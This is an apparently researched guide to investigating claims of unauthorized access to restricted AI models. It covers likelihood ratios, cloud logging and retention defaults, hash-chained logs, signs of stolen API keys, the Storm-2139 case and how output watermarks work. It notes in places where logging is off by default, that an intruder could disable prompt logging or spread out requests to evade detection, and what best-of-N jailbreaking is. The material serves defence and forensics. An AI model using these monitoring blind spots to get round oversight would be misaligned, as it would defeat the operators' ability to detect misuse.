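A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In Zhang and colleagues' controlled test, genuine models passed the LLMmap check 97% of the time and substitutes passed 5% of the time, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 19 (0.97 / 0.05). The ratio was about 5 for a second method, which compares the overall distribution of answers.

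To update a belief, an investigator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here is an example with invented figures. An investigator is assessing a claim that someone outside the developer got a prompt through to the restricted model. Before seeing any evidence, the investigator puts the odds that the claim is true at 1 to 4, perhaps because most such claims turn out to be false.

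| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Screenshot | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Live demonstration | 10 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Matched challenge string | 1,000 | 5,000 to 1 | 99.98% |

The ratio for the challenge string is only 1,000 because an employee may have pasted in the string, or someone may have made a mistake when searching the logs. Coincidence is a smaller risk than these.

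Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. A screenshot and a demonstration from the same source are not independent. Someone who has built a fake chat window for the demonstration can take the screenshot from it, so the screenshot may add nothing. Without the screenshot, the odds are 2.5 to 1 (71%) after the demonstration and 2,500 to 1 after the matched string. Treating the screenshot as independent evidence makes little difference once there is a matched string, but it could matter to a newspaper deciding whether to publish after the demonstration.

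Even if the odds are 5,000 to 1 that the claimant reached the model, the odds that the access was unauthorized can be much lower. Suppose that one in five people who can reach the model and boast about it are approved users. The odds of unauthorized access are then only about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second challenge string would not raise these odds, because an approved user would also pass that test.

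## What do usage logs record, and what does finding nothing in them mean?

A challenge string shows whether a claimant can reach a restricted model now. To establish past access, the developer has to search its logs, the records that its software writes as it handles each request. A matching entry can confirm the access, but an empty search does not rule it out, because the software may never have recorded the request or may have deleted the record before the search.

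### What one request leaves behind

Each step in handling a request can produce its own record. Checking the API key produces an authentication record, which shows the account the key belongs to. The server can also record request metadata, which is everything about the request except its text, and may store the prompt and output separately. A billing system counts the tokens. If the request went through a cloud company, the customer's cloud account may also get an audit entry showing who called which service and when.

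| Record | Who usually holds it | How long it lasts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication record | The developer, or the cloud company that received the request | The holder decides | Whose credential sent the request? |
| Request metadata | The developer or the cloud company | The holder decides | When did the request arrive, from which network address, and for which model? |
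| Prompt and output | The developer, the cloud company or the customer | 30 days by default for Anthropic's Mythos-class models; no time at all under zero data retention | What did the user ask for and get? |
| Billing counts | Whoever sends the bill | Usually as long as accounting rules require | How much did the account use the model? |
| Cloud audit entry | The customer, in its cloud account | 90 days in Amazon's free history; 30 days by default on Google Cloud, once the customer turns it on | Which of the customer's users or programs made the call? |

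CloudTrail is the audit log for Amazon Web Services (AWS). The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* contains the user's name, the ID of the access key, the time, the network address and the model, but no prompt text. When a model streams its answer piece by piece, CloudTrail adds a second entry with the token counts. In AWS's example, the user sent 18,694 tokens and got 356 back. An investigator could infer that someone submitted a text the length of a long report and received a few paragraphs, but not what the text contained. The two entries have the same event name, so an investigator who counts both will count each streamed call twice.

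Billing counts can expose gaps in the other records. If a partner's prompt log for May adds up to two million tokens but the bill is for three million, the log is missing a third of the usage. The missing requests could have come from an intruder or from one of the partner's own programs that uses an endpoint without logging.

### Records that are off by default

Cloud customers control many of these records and often have to turn them on. The table shows the default settings for the customer's own logs.

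| Platform | Record of each model call | Text of prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, `bedrock-runtime` endpoint | On | Off |
| Amazon Bedrock, `bedrock-mantle` endpoint | Off | Not available |
| Google Cloud | Off | Off |
| Microsoft Azure, for OpenAI's models | Off | Not available without a separate product |

Amazon's two endpoints log model calls differently, which could mislead an investigator. On `bedrock-runtime`, CloudTrail logs the calls automatically, and customers can view the past 90 days of them in a record that AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* calls "immutable". On `bedrock-mantle`, customers must turn on this logging and pay for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. The separate log of prompts and outputs does not capture `bedrock-mantle` calls, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch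 Logs and Amazon S3*. If a thief used a partner's key on `bedrock-mantle` and the partner had kept the default settings, the partner would find no entry for those calls, even if it looked the same day.

An intruder with enough permissions could also turn off prompt logging on `bedrock-runtime`. CloudTrail should record that change by default, so an investigator who finds a gap in the prompt log can check whether someone turned logging off.

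According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, the company's audit log contains the caller's identity and network address but no text, while its request-response log contains the text but not the identity or address. To find out who sent a suspicious prompt, an investigator would have to match entries in the two logs, for instance by time and model, which is harder when many people use the model at once.

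The identity in Google's audit log may not be a person either. Every request with a standard API key appears under a single service account (an account for a program), regardless of who sent it. Requests with an "express mode" key leave no audit entry that the customer can see. Customers have to enable these audit logs themselves (Google Cloud, *Agent Platform audit logging information*). The entries then last 30 days by default, according to the developer blog kenzo0107 (2026). Google keeps records of administrative changes for a fixed 400 days.

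Customers can also save money by logging only a sample of their prompts, an option in Google Cloud's request-response log. If each request has a 10% chance of being logged, the chance that the log contains at least one of an intruder's requests is 98.5% (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) when the intruder sends 40, but only 41% when the intruder sends five. For Claude models, this log works on Google's regional endpoints but not on its global one.

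Azure collects usage metrics automatically but keeps detailed resource logs only after the customer creates a "diagnostic setting", according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. Even then, the built-in logs omit prompts and outputs, as Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration* notes. To record them, a customer can send requests through a separate gateway, which Microsoft's *Implement logging and monitoring for Azure OpenAI models* recommends for logging that Azure OpenAI doesn't provide.

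For Claude on Microsoft Foundry, two companies hold the relevant records. Microsoft manages identity and billing, and Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs, according to a May 2026 answer on Microsoft Learn. An investigator might therefore need Microsoft's help to identify the caller and Anthropic's to read the prompt.

The US State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion by Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China, through a log available only to customers on a more expensive plan. Yet customers who have never had an incident have little reason to pay for extra logs.

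### Why customers object to keeping prompts

The text of prompts and outputs is the best evidence of what someone did with a model, but it is the most sensitive record. A Glasswing company's prompts to Mythos may contain its source code and descriptions of security flaws it has not yet fixed, so attackers would have reason to steal stored prompts. Many businesses therefore choose zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them.

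Anthropic ended that option by default for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, on 9 June 2026. It now stores the text of every prompt and output for 30 days, on every platform, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same forbidden request in hundreds of slightly altered forms, hoping the model will answer one. Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

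Which company stores the text depends on the platform. Anthropic stores it for customers of its own developer platform. Amazon stores the text from Bedrock and does not share it with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Google also stores it, but customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share it with Anthropic, according to Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring. Bedrock had a similar requirement in June, when AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", as quoted in a critical post by the security firm Securosis. An investigator has to know which arrangement applied on the date of the request.

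Bedrock currently refuses requests to Fable 5 from accounts that have zero data retention and no exemption. If an account without an exemption made a successful request, Amazon should therefore have stored text from it for up to 30 days, even if the customer had turned off its own logs.

The 30-day rule began two months after the reported access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic already kept text from organisations without zero data retention, so the rule changed nothing for them. Whether the Discord group's prompts were kept may therefore depend on whether the vendor had zero data retention in April.

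Thirty days is also short compared with how long an intrusion can go unnoticed. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July. If unauthorized use went unnoticed for three months, the text from the first two months would be gone unless an automated system had flagged it. Requests for simple websites, such as those the Discord group described, would be unlikely to trigger a flag.

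Even so, many customers thought 30 days was too long. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* reported that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) said that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing the data conflicted with privacy rules. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies that add another trusted data vendor have to notify all their customers and update contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports.

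Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concluded that customers objected to who was doing the review rather than to being reviewed. It also noted that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that detection required specifically 30 days. These are fair objections to Anthropic holding the text, but weaker arguments for deleting it immediately, since the customer may also need it if someone steals one of its keys.

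### Monitoring text that the developer cannot read

Anthropic and OpenAI have both designed systems that try to detect misuse without letting their employees read customers' prompts.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account under their own encryption keys, and The Stack reported that they can also set their own retention policies. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen or leaked credentials, and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the window. An intruder could try to avoid detection by spreading requests over a longer period.

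According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, this system's storage in the customer's own account is still planned, and eligible customers have zero data retention until 31 December 2026. In the meantime, an investigator may find less text for these customers than either the 30-day rule or the finished system would provide. Anthropic's announcement mentions only Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for this exemption, so the restricted Mythos models apparently remain under the 30-day rule.

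OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the text can stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they raise an alert, the customer gets all of it, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to begin the wider rollout in September.

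| Arrangement | What the developer's investigator can see | What the customer's investigator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention with no further monitoring | No stored text | Only what the customer logged itself |
| 30-day retention on Anthropic's own platform | Stored text, through a controlled review process | Only what the customer logged itself |
| 30-day retention on Amazon Bedrock | No stored text, unless the customer shares its own logs | Only what the customer logged itself |
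| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with storage in the customer's cloud | No stored text, unless the customer shares it | Stored text and alerts |
| Private Safety Processing | The category and severity of alerts, plus any text the customer shares | Stored text and full alerts |

With either new system, a developer that suspects unauthorized access through a customer's account needs that customer's help to find out what the user did. The customer should be willing to help when an outsider has stolen a key, because it is a victim and wants to know what happened. It has less reason to help when its own employees lent out a login or resold access, because it would be handing over evidence against itself.

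A developer may keep some records even under a zero data retention policy. Willing advises buyers to ask whether the policy also covers metadata, telemetry (automatic measurements of how a service is running) and safety signals. A developer that deletes every prompt but keeps request metadata may be able to establish that access occurred and how long it lasted.

### Detecting changes to a log

A log is weak evidence if someone could have edited it, and an intruder or a dishonest administrator may have a reason to. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by using a hash, a short string that a program computes from data. Changing even one character of the data changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same one.

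The log links its entries in a chain:

1. The system writes the first entry and computes its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, includes the first entry's hash in it, and computes a hash of the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each hash depends on all the entries before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and someone deletes a network address from entry 500. The hash of entry 500 changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. The forger can repair the mismatch by recomputing every hash from 500 to 1,000, but this changes the final hash. The developer therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the forger does not control, such as an outside auditor. Otherwise, an administrator with full control of the log could rewrite half of it and leave a consistent chain. The outside copy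 also helps show whether someone has removed entries from the end.

Hash chains cannot reveal a request that the system never logged. If a thief called a `bedrock-mantle` endpoint with logging off, the calls would be missing from the chain and every hash would still match. The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If a thief uses an engineer's key, the log will attribute the thief's requests to the engineer.

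Companies often use stronger words than "tamper-evident". Anthropic keeps a "tamper-proof log" of each time an employee opens stored conversations, though this records its reviewers' activity, not who used the model. Google also uses "tamper-proof" to describe how it shares prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Neither company's documentation explains how the tamper-proofing works. But Google sends the data in real time, which gives some protection because a customer that later edits its own log cannot edit Anthropic's copy.

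### What an empty search is worth

Suppose the developer searches its logs and finds no sign of unauthorized access. Let *d* be the probability that the search would have found a trace if the access had happened. The probability of finding nothing is then 1 − *d* if the access happened, and 1 if it did not (assuming the search raises no false alarms). The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore 1 − *d*:

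odds after finding nothing = odds before the search × (1 − *d*)

If the odds were even and *d* is 0.9, the new odds are 0.1 to 1, a probability of about 9%. If *d* is only 0.4, the odds are 0.6 to 1, or about 38%. The result also depends on how credible the claim was before the search:

| Probability before the search | After an empty search, *d* = 0.4 | After an empty search, *d* = 0.9 | After an empty search, *d* = 0.99 |
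|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 38% | 9% | 1% |
| 83% | 75% | 33% | 5% |

In the invented example of the previous section, a screenshot and a live demonstration raised the probability that a claim was true to 83%. If a fairly good search, with a *d* of 0.9, then found nothing, there would still be a one-in-three chance that the access happened.

Investigators can easily overestimate *d*, because a search succeeds only if the system records the request, the record survives until the search, and the investigators recognise it. Suppose the probabilities of these steps are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.7, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying them gives a *d* of about 0.4, which is lower than any of the three. Recognition may be the weakest step when the intruder has a stolen key, because each request can look like the owner's ordinary work, and the size of the log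 can make recognition harder still.

Searching a second log helps only if it could show access that the first one missed. Two independent searches that find nothing, each with a *d* of 0.4, would reduce a 50% probability of access to about 26%. But if a partner searches both its CloudTrail history and its Bedrock prompt log, and the intruder used `bedrock-mantle`, neither log records the calls by default. The second empty search then leaves the probability at 38%, the same as after the first.

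In April, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors. That statement is hard to weigh because Anthropic did not publish which logs it had searched, how far back they went, or whether any of them had been off, so outsiders could not estimate *d*.

A developer can measure part of *d* by having a colleague send 20 requests through the suspected route, without telling the investigators when or under which account, and counting how many the investigators find. If they find 18, their search detects about 90% of recent requests like those. The estimate is rough with only 20 requests, and it does not apply to April if the logging settings have changed since then or the April records have expired.

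## How can account records show that someone else was using a credential?

When a thief uses a valid credential, the developer's log shows ordinary requests from an approved account. Investigators therefore look for signs that a second person has been using the credential. These signs can be good evidence, but they rarely show whether the second person had approval.

### Why a stolen key looks normal

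A copied key works as well for a thief as for its owner. The thief doesn't need to guess a password, so there is no run of failed logins to notice.

The owner of a hijacked account usually keeps using it alongside the intruder, so the two users' activity has to be separated. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) did this by building a profile of the owner's usual locations and user-agent strings (the short text with which a browser or program identifies itself), then using rules to pick out activity that did not fit.

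A profile of an account's normal use is built from past activity, which doesn't exist for a new model. The Discord group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, when few accounts could have had an established pattern of using it. A profile also fails if the second person used the credential from the start, because that person's habits become part of what looks normal.

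### Signs of a second user

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| A new network or device | The owner bought a laptop, is working from home or moved a program to another server |
| Overlapping sessions in distant places | One session goes through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, or programs in two data centres share a key |
| Activity at new hours | The owner is travelling, or a program now runs overnight |
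| A jump in volume | The company launched a product, or a faulty program keeps repeating a request |
| A new language or subject | The owner changed projects or is translating documents |
| Requests for a model the account never used | The owner is trying a new release, or an update changed a program's default model |

How strongly a login pattern suggests that someone else is using a credential depends on the type of credential. Suppose an account logs in from London and, an hour later, from Singapore, about 10,900 km away. Nobody can travel that fast, so if this is one engineer's personal login and she doesn't use a VPN, someone else probably has her password. The same pattern with an API key is very weak evidence, because a company may run its software in both cities.

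Counting network addresses has a similar problem, because people switch networks for ordinary reasons. *Minimally Intrusive Access Management to Content Delivery Networks* (2024) deals with pirates who watch video using a paying customer's token. Some monitoring tools can't distinguish between sessions that share a token. The researchers flagged customers with many addresses, but to allow for ordinary network switching, they also checked how many requests each customer made.

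A jump in the number of requests can be a sign that someone else is using a credential. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarises an investigation by Google's threat-intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. An approved company's own software could also send requests at that rate, so an investigator has to compare the rate with the account's past use. An unauthorized user who asks the model for only a few simple websites a day will not cause a jump.

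Requests for unfamiliar models are often more useful. In 2024, the security company Sysdig saw attackers move from using models already available in a victim's account to trying to turn on others. In several cases Google investigated, the victim had never activated the AI service. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security incident.

If an account requests a restricted model it isn't approved to use, that is a reason to check who has the key, even if the service refused the request.

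Investigators can also look for a change in behaviour. *Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2014) used only film ratings to identify 4,072 Netflix accounts with several users, out of about 54,000 accounts that had each rated more than 500 films. The accounts were probably shared by people in one household. A team that shares a login to an AI model could produce the same mixture of tastes and subjects.

*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) studied an online team game in which players sometimes let someone better play on their accounts. Its method compares an account's recent play with its earlier play, using features such as the player's preferred positions. It detected eight of ten accounts in a controlled test. With so few accounts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The method also flagged 15 other accounts, but the researchers could not verify that anyone had misused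 them.

Even clear evidence that several people used a credential does not show that it was stolen. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026), a study of shared streaming accounts, found one with at least nine users, some of them strangers to each other. One participant had used an account for more than a year and a half without meeting its owner. If someone lent a friend their account for a restricted model, the credential was not stolen, but the friend's access could still be unauthorized.

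### Linking accounts into clusters

One person may also use several accounts, either to avoid limits or to keep going after the developer closes one. To find these accounts, investigators build a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two that have a link. The link could be a payment card, a network address, a device or timing, such as one account starting up minutes after another closes. A cluster of connected accounts may belong to one person or organisation. Developers faced this problem in the 2026 distillation campaigns, in which outsiders collected models' answers to train other models.

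*Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses* (2015) gives a simple method for building clusters. The researchers were looking for students who used one account to collect correct answers and another to submit them. As one of several filters, they grouped accounts by username and most-used network address across 115 courses:

1. Put each combination of username and address in its own group.
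2. Merge all groups that have the same address.
3. Merge all groups that have the same username.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Suppose Ana and Ben mostly use the same address in one course, and Ben and Carla mostly use another address in a second course. The method puts all three in one group, even though Ana and Carla have never shared an address. This lets the method detect someone who switches networks, but a single false link can also join two groups of innocent people.

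Linking accounts that share an internet address creates many false links in an office, where everyone may use the same address. If 200 approved engineers work there, linking every pair gives 19,900 links (200 × 199 / 2). An investigator who finds one stolen account at that address could mistake the whole office for a criminal network.

Commercial proxies pass on their customers' traffic, so two unrelated customers may appear under one address. A single customer who rotates through many addresses appears to be several people. A shared proxy address may therefore show only that two people bought the same service.

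*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) reports that information about which addresses have many users is rarely available at scale. The researchers instead identified shared addresses by the shape of their traffic. One person's requests come in bursts, whereas requests from a large crowd form a smooth curve that rises and falls with the time of day. They found these curves in the logs of a content delivery network, a company that serves web pages for many sites. A developer with a few hundred approved users would usually see too little traffic from each address to use this method on its own logs.

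Investigators can reduce false links by searching only the date of a theft, because an address may belong to someone else a week later. *Crime Scene Re-investigation* (2017) started from 23 confirmed account thefts on a server of the online game Aion. The researchers listed the addresses that the stolen accounts had used, then examined other accounts that connected from those addresses on the same date as a theft. Investigators should also remove the real owner's home and office addresses from the list, or the search will lead to the victim's family and colleagues.

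A rare link between accounts should count for more than a common one. Two accounts that share a personal payment card and a device are much more likely to have the same user than two that share an airport's wireless network. The graph should also include deleted accounts. Google's investigators found an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived accounts inside a victim's cloud environment, a method the investigators call "burn and rotate", and a list of current accounts would miss most of these.

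### The Storm-2139 case

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that allegedly used customers' stolen keys to sell access to AI services. One of these services was Azure OpenAI, which Microsoft offers only to customers who meet its eligibility criteria. The details below are Microsoft's allegations, not court findings.

In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team learned that someone was using a customer's key to create sexualised pictures of celebrities, according to the company's May 2025 account. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in its lawsuit over the keys, states that the company noticed the prohibited content first and discovered the theft when it investigated.

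Someone using harmless prompts might not have attracted attention. The complaint also covers three newly discovered users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who allegedly gained access but did not seem to have made prohibited content.

Microsoft reconstructed how the requests reached Azure. A user typed a prompt into a program called de3u, which sent it to a proxy server. The proxy forwarded it to Azure with a stolen key, then saved the resulting image on a rented Amazon computer in Virginia. Because the requests came through the proxy, the network addresses in Azure's logs would not have led straight to the users. But the proxy also logged prompts, which created another record of the activity.

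The records did not fully explain how the group got the keys. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Microsoft's January 2025 announcement of the lawsuit, Masada wrote that the group had collected exposed credentials from public websites. But in the amended complaint in February, Microsoft said the precise method was unknown for some of the keys. In May, Microsoft said the keys belonged to customers who had left them exposed on a public platform. Usage logs are little help in establishing how a key was taken, because copying it leaves no trace in them until someone uses it.

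Microsoft also did not initially know who the people were. When it sued ten unnamed defendants in December 2024, it could identify them only by websites, stolen keys and software tools, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court let Microsoft seize one of the websites, redirect its traffic to the company's investigators, and start gathering evidence from others earlier than usual.

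The publicity then produced more evidence. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) includes screenshots of people guessing at the defendants' identities online. In one post, someone claimed that a developer known as "Fiz" had leaked a real first name on two coding sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name. By 27 February 2025, Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

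Several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One wrote, "The old guys you are trying to sue don't even sell anything," according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. Such tips can help an investigator decide where to look, but the sender may be trying to protect a friend or get rid of a competitor. In its complaint, Microsoft attributes the names to "investigation and discovery" but does not give the evidence for each person, so outsiders cannot tell how much it relied on tips.

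### Why most alerts can be false

Thieves can find many exposed credentials for AI services. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 in 2025, 81% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding exposed credentials, and its count does not show how many were misused. Many may not work. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 24,008 unique secrets on public GitHub pages in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and 2,117 of them were valid.

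Thieves who use a stolen key can run up large bills. Sugue's figures, which include charges of more than $100,000 in a day, come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). In one case, a reseller passed almost $1 million in costs to a victim while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use.

But even if theft is a serious problem, only a few of a developer's accounts may be misused at any time. A detector that seems accurate can then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 20,000 accounts are misused, and a detector catches 90% of misused accounts with a false positive rate of 1%:

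- It flags 9 of the 10 misused accounts.
- It flags about 200 of the 19,990 innocent accounts.
- Only 9 of about 209 flags are right, or about 4%.

The detector's flag raises the chance that an account is being misused from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 23. That justifies a closer look, but suspending every flagged account would cut off about 22 innocent customers for each misused account it stopped.

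A second sign can greatly improve the result if it is independent of the first. For example, if the detector looks for new networks, the second sign could be a request for a model the account has never used. If this sign appears in 80% of misused accounts and 2% of innocent ones, whether or not they have changed networks, about 7 misused accounts and 4 innocent ones would show both signs.

| Accounts flagged for | Misused | Innocent | Share of flags that are right |
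|---|---|---|---|
| The first sign | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Both signs, if independent | 7.2 | 4 | 64% |
| Both signs, if half the innocent accounts with the first also show the second | 7.2 | 100 | 7% |

In the last row, the two signs often have the same innocent cause, such as a new project that uses both a new server and a new model. Even when the signs are independent, requiring both means the developer misses about three of the ten misused accounts instead of one.

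Searching fewer accounts also reduces false alarms. Suppose a credible source says that someone is misusing one of a vendor's 40 accounts. If that is true, the original detector has a 90% chance of flagging the misused account and will flag an average of 0.4 innocent ones, so about 70% of its flags will be right. If the source's claim has only an even chance of being true, that share falls to about 53%.

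## Can a watermark trace an output to a model or an account?

Sometimes the only evidence of unauthorized access is a text, such as a list of security flaws that someone posts online and credits to a restricted model. The developer can test the text if its models add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that someone with the key can detect. Unlike model fingerprinting, this test needs no new answers from the model.

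The detectors that Anthropic and OpenAI describe can link a text to their own company's models, but they do not identify an account. A watermark that identifies an account is possible but easier to misread.

### How a red-green watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random according to them. The red-green watermark, which researchers at the University of Maryland introduced in 2023, changes the scores. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, describe the steps:

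1. **Split the vocabulary.** Software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes as the preceding tokens change.
2. **Favour green tokens.** The software adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before the model picks one.
3. **Count green tokens.** To test a text, a detector with the same key rebuilds the lists at each position and counts how many tokens are green. It does not need the model.

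The bonus of 3 that Luan and colleagues used makes a green token about 20 times more likely relative to a red one (e³ ≈ 20). If "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% probability and only "grey" is green, the bonus raises the probability of "grey" to 95%. The watermark is weaker in predictable text, where the bonus changes fewer choices. If a red token has a 99.9% probability before the bonus, the model will still pick it about 98% of the time, even if every alternative is green.

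The detector then calculates how far the green count is from what chance would produce. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, give the formula:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

- *T* is the number of tokens in the text.
- *g* is the number of green tokens.
- *γ* (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary that is green, so *γT* is the green count expected by chance.
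- *z* is the distance from that expected count, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. An unmarked text would average about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. So *z* is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Under the normal curve, an unmarked text has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring that high.

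This is strong evidence about a single text that an investigator had a reason to test. It is much weaker if the developer found the text by scanning the web, because ten million unmarked texts would produce about 110 false hits at that threshold.

The normal curve is also only an approximation. The exact calculation that Luan and colleagues use gives a chance of about 1 in 75,000. Their detector requires 1 in 100,000 or less, so this text would fall one green token short of detection.

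Length matters a great deal. If 65% of the tokens are green, the result depends on *T* as follows:

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

These chances are correct only if each token is an independent trial. A text that repeats a phrase also repeats its colours, so Luan and colleagues count each combination of a token and the tokens before it only once. They tested several detectors on a million unmarked texts, using a threshold that should have given 10 false positives. Their own detector gave 6, but an older one called SelfHash gave 136. An investigator should therefore ask for a detector's measured false positive rate as well as its theoretical one.

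### Marks that leave the probabilities unchanged

The bonus for green tokens can make a model's answers worse. In Luan and colleagues' tests on a small Qwen model, the watermark lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81% to 78% and on programming problems from 55% to 50%.

Other schemes avoid this by leaving the model's probabilities alone and changing only the source of randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the idea in 2022. His method, as described in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), uses the key and the last few tokens to give every candidate token a number *R* between 0 and 1. The software then calculates R^(1/p) for each candidate, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, and picks the token with the highest result.

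Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 80% and another word 20%. If their *R* values are 0.5 and 0.7, the results are 0.42 and 0.17, so the first word wins. If the values are 0.2 and 0.9, the results are 0.13 and 0.59, so the second wins. Across many contexts, the first word wins 80% of the time, as it would without the watermark.

The detector can still find a pattern, because the winning tokens tend to have high *R* values. It adds up −ln(1 − *R*) over all the tokens. In unmarked text, the average is 1 per token. In marked text, it is 1.5 for tokens the model gave a 50% probability, but still 1 for tokens the model was certain of.

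The drawback is that the same prompt always produces the same answer. TextSeal, which Meta developed, alternates at random between two keys to restore some variety. Google's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain. A small example with three rounds works like this:

1. The software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
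2. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for the first round goes through, and a random choice breaks ties.
4. The four winners meet in a second round and the last two in a third, using the scores for those rounds. The final winner becomes the next token.

The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text. This average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. When each match has only two competitors, the probability of each token stays the same on average across keys.

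Users seem not to notice these watermarks. Dathathri and colleagues found no loss of quality in a trial on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini. Sander and colleagues asked people to compare 6,000 pairs of watermarked and unmarked answers. People preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and rated the rest as ties. The watermarked model did slightly worse at programming, mostly because it left out small formatting details such as a line that imports a library.

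*SoK* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that watermarks were not ready for real-world use because they made models less useful. The two large comparisons suggest that this objection applies much less to SynthID-Text and TextSeal than to marks that favour certain words, for which it is reasonable.

It is harder to say which scheme is easiest to detect. Google's researchers found that SynthID-Text beat Aaronson's method, Meta's researchers found that TextSeal beat SynthID-Text, and OpenAI says its own scheme matched or beat the others it tested.

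### Short, predictable and edited texts

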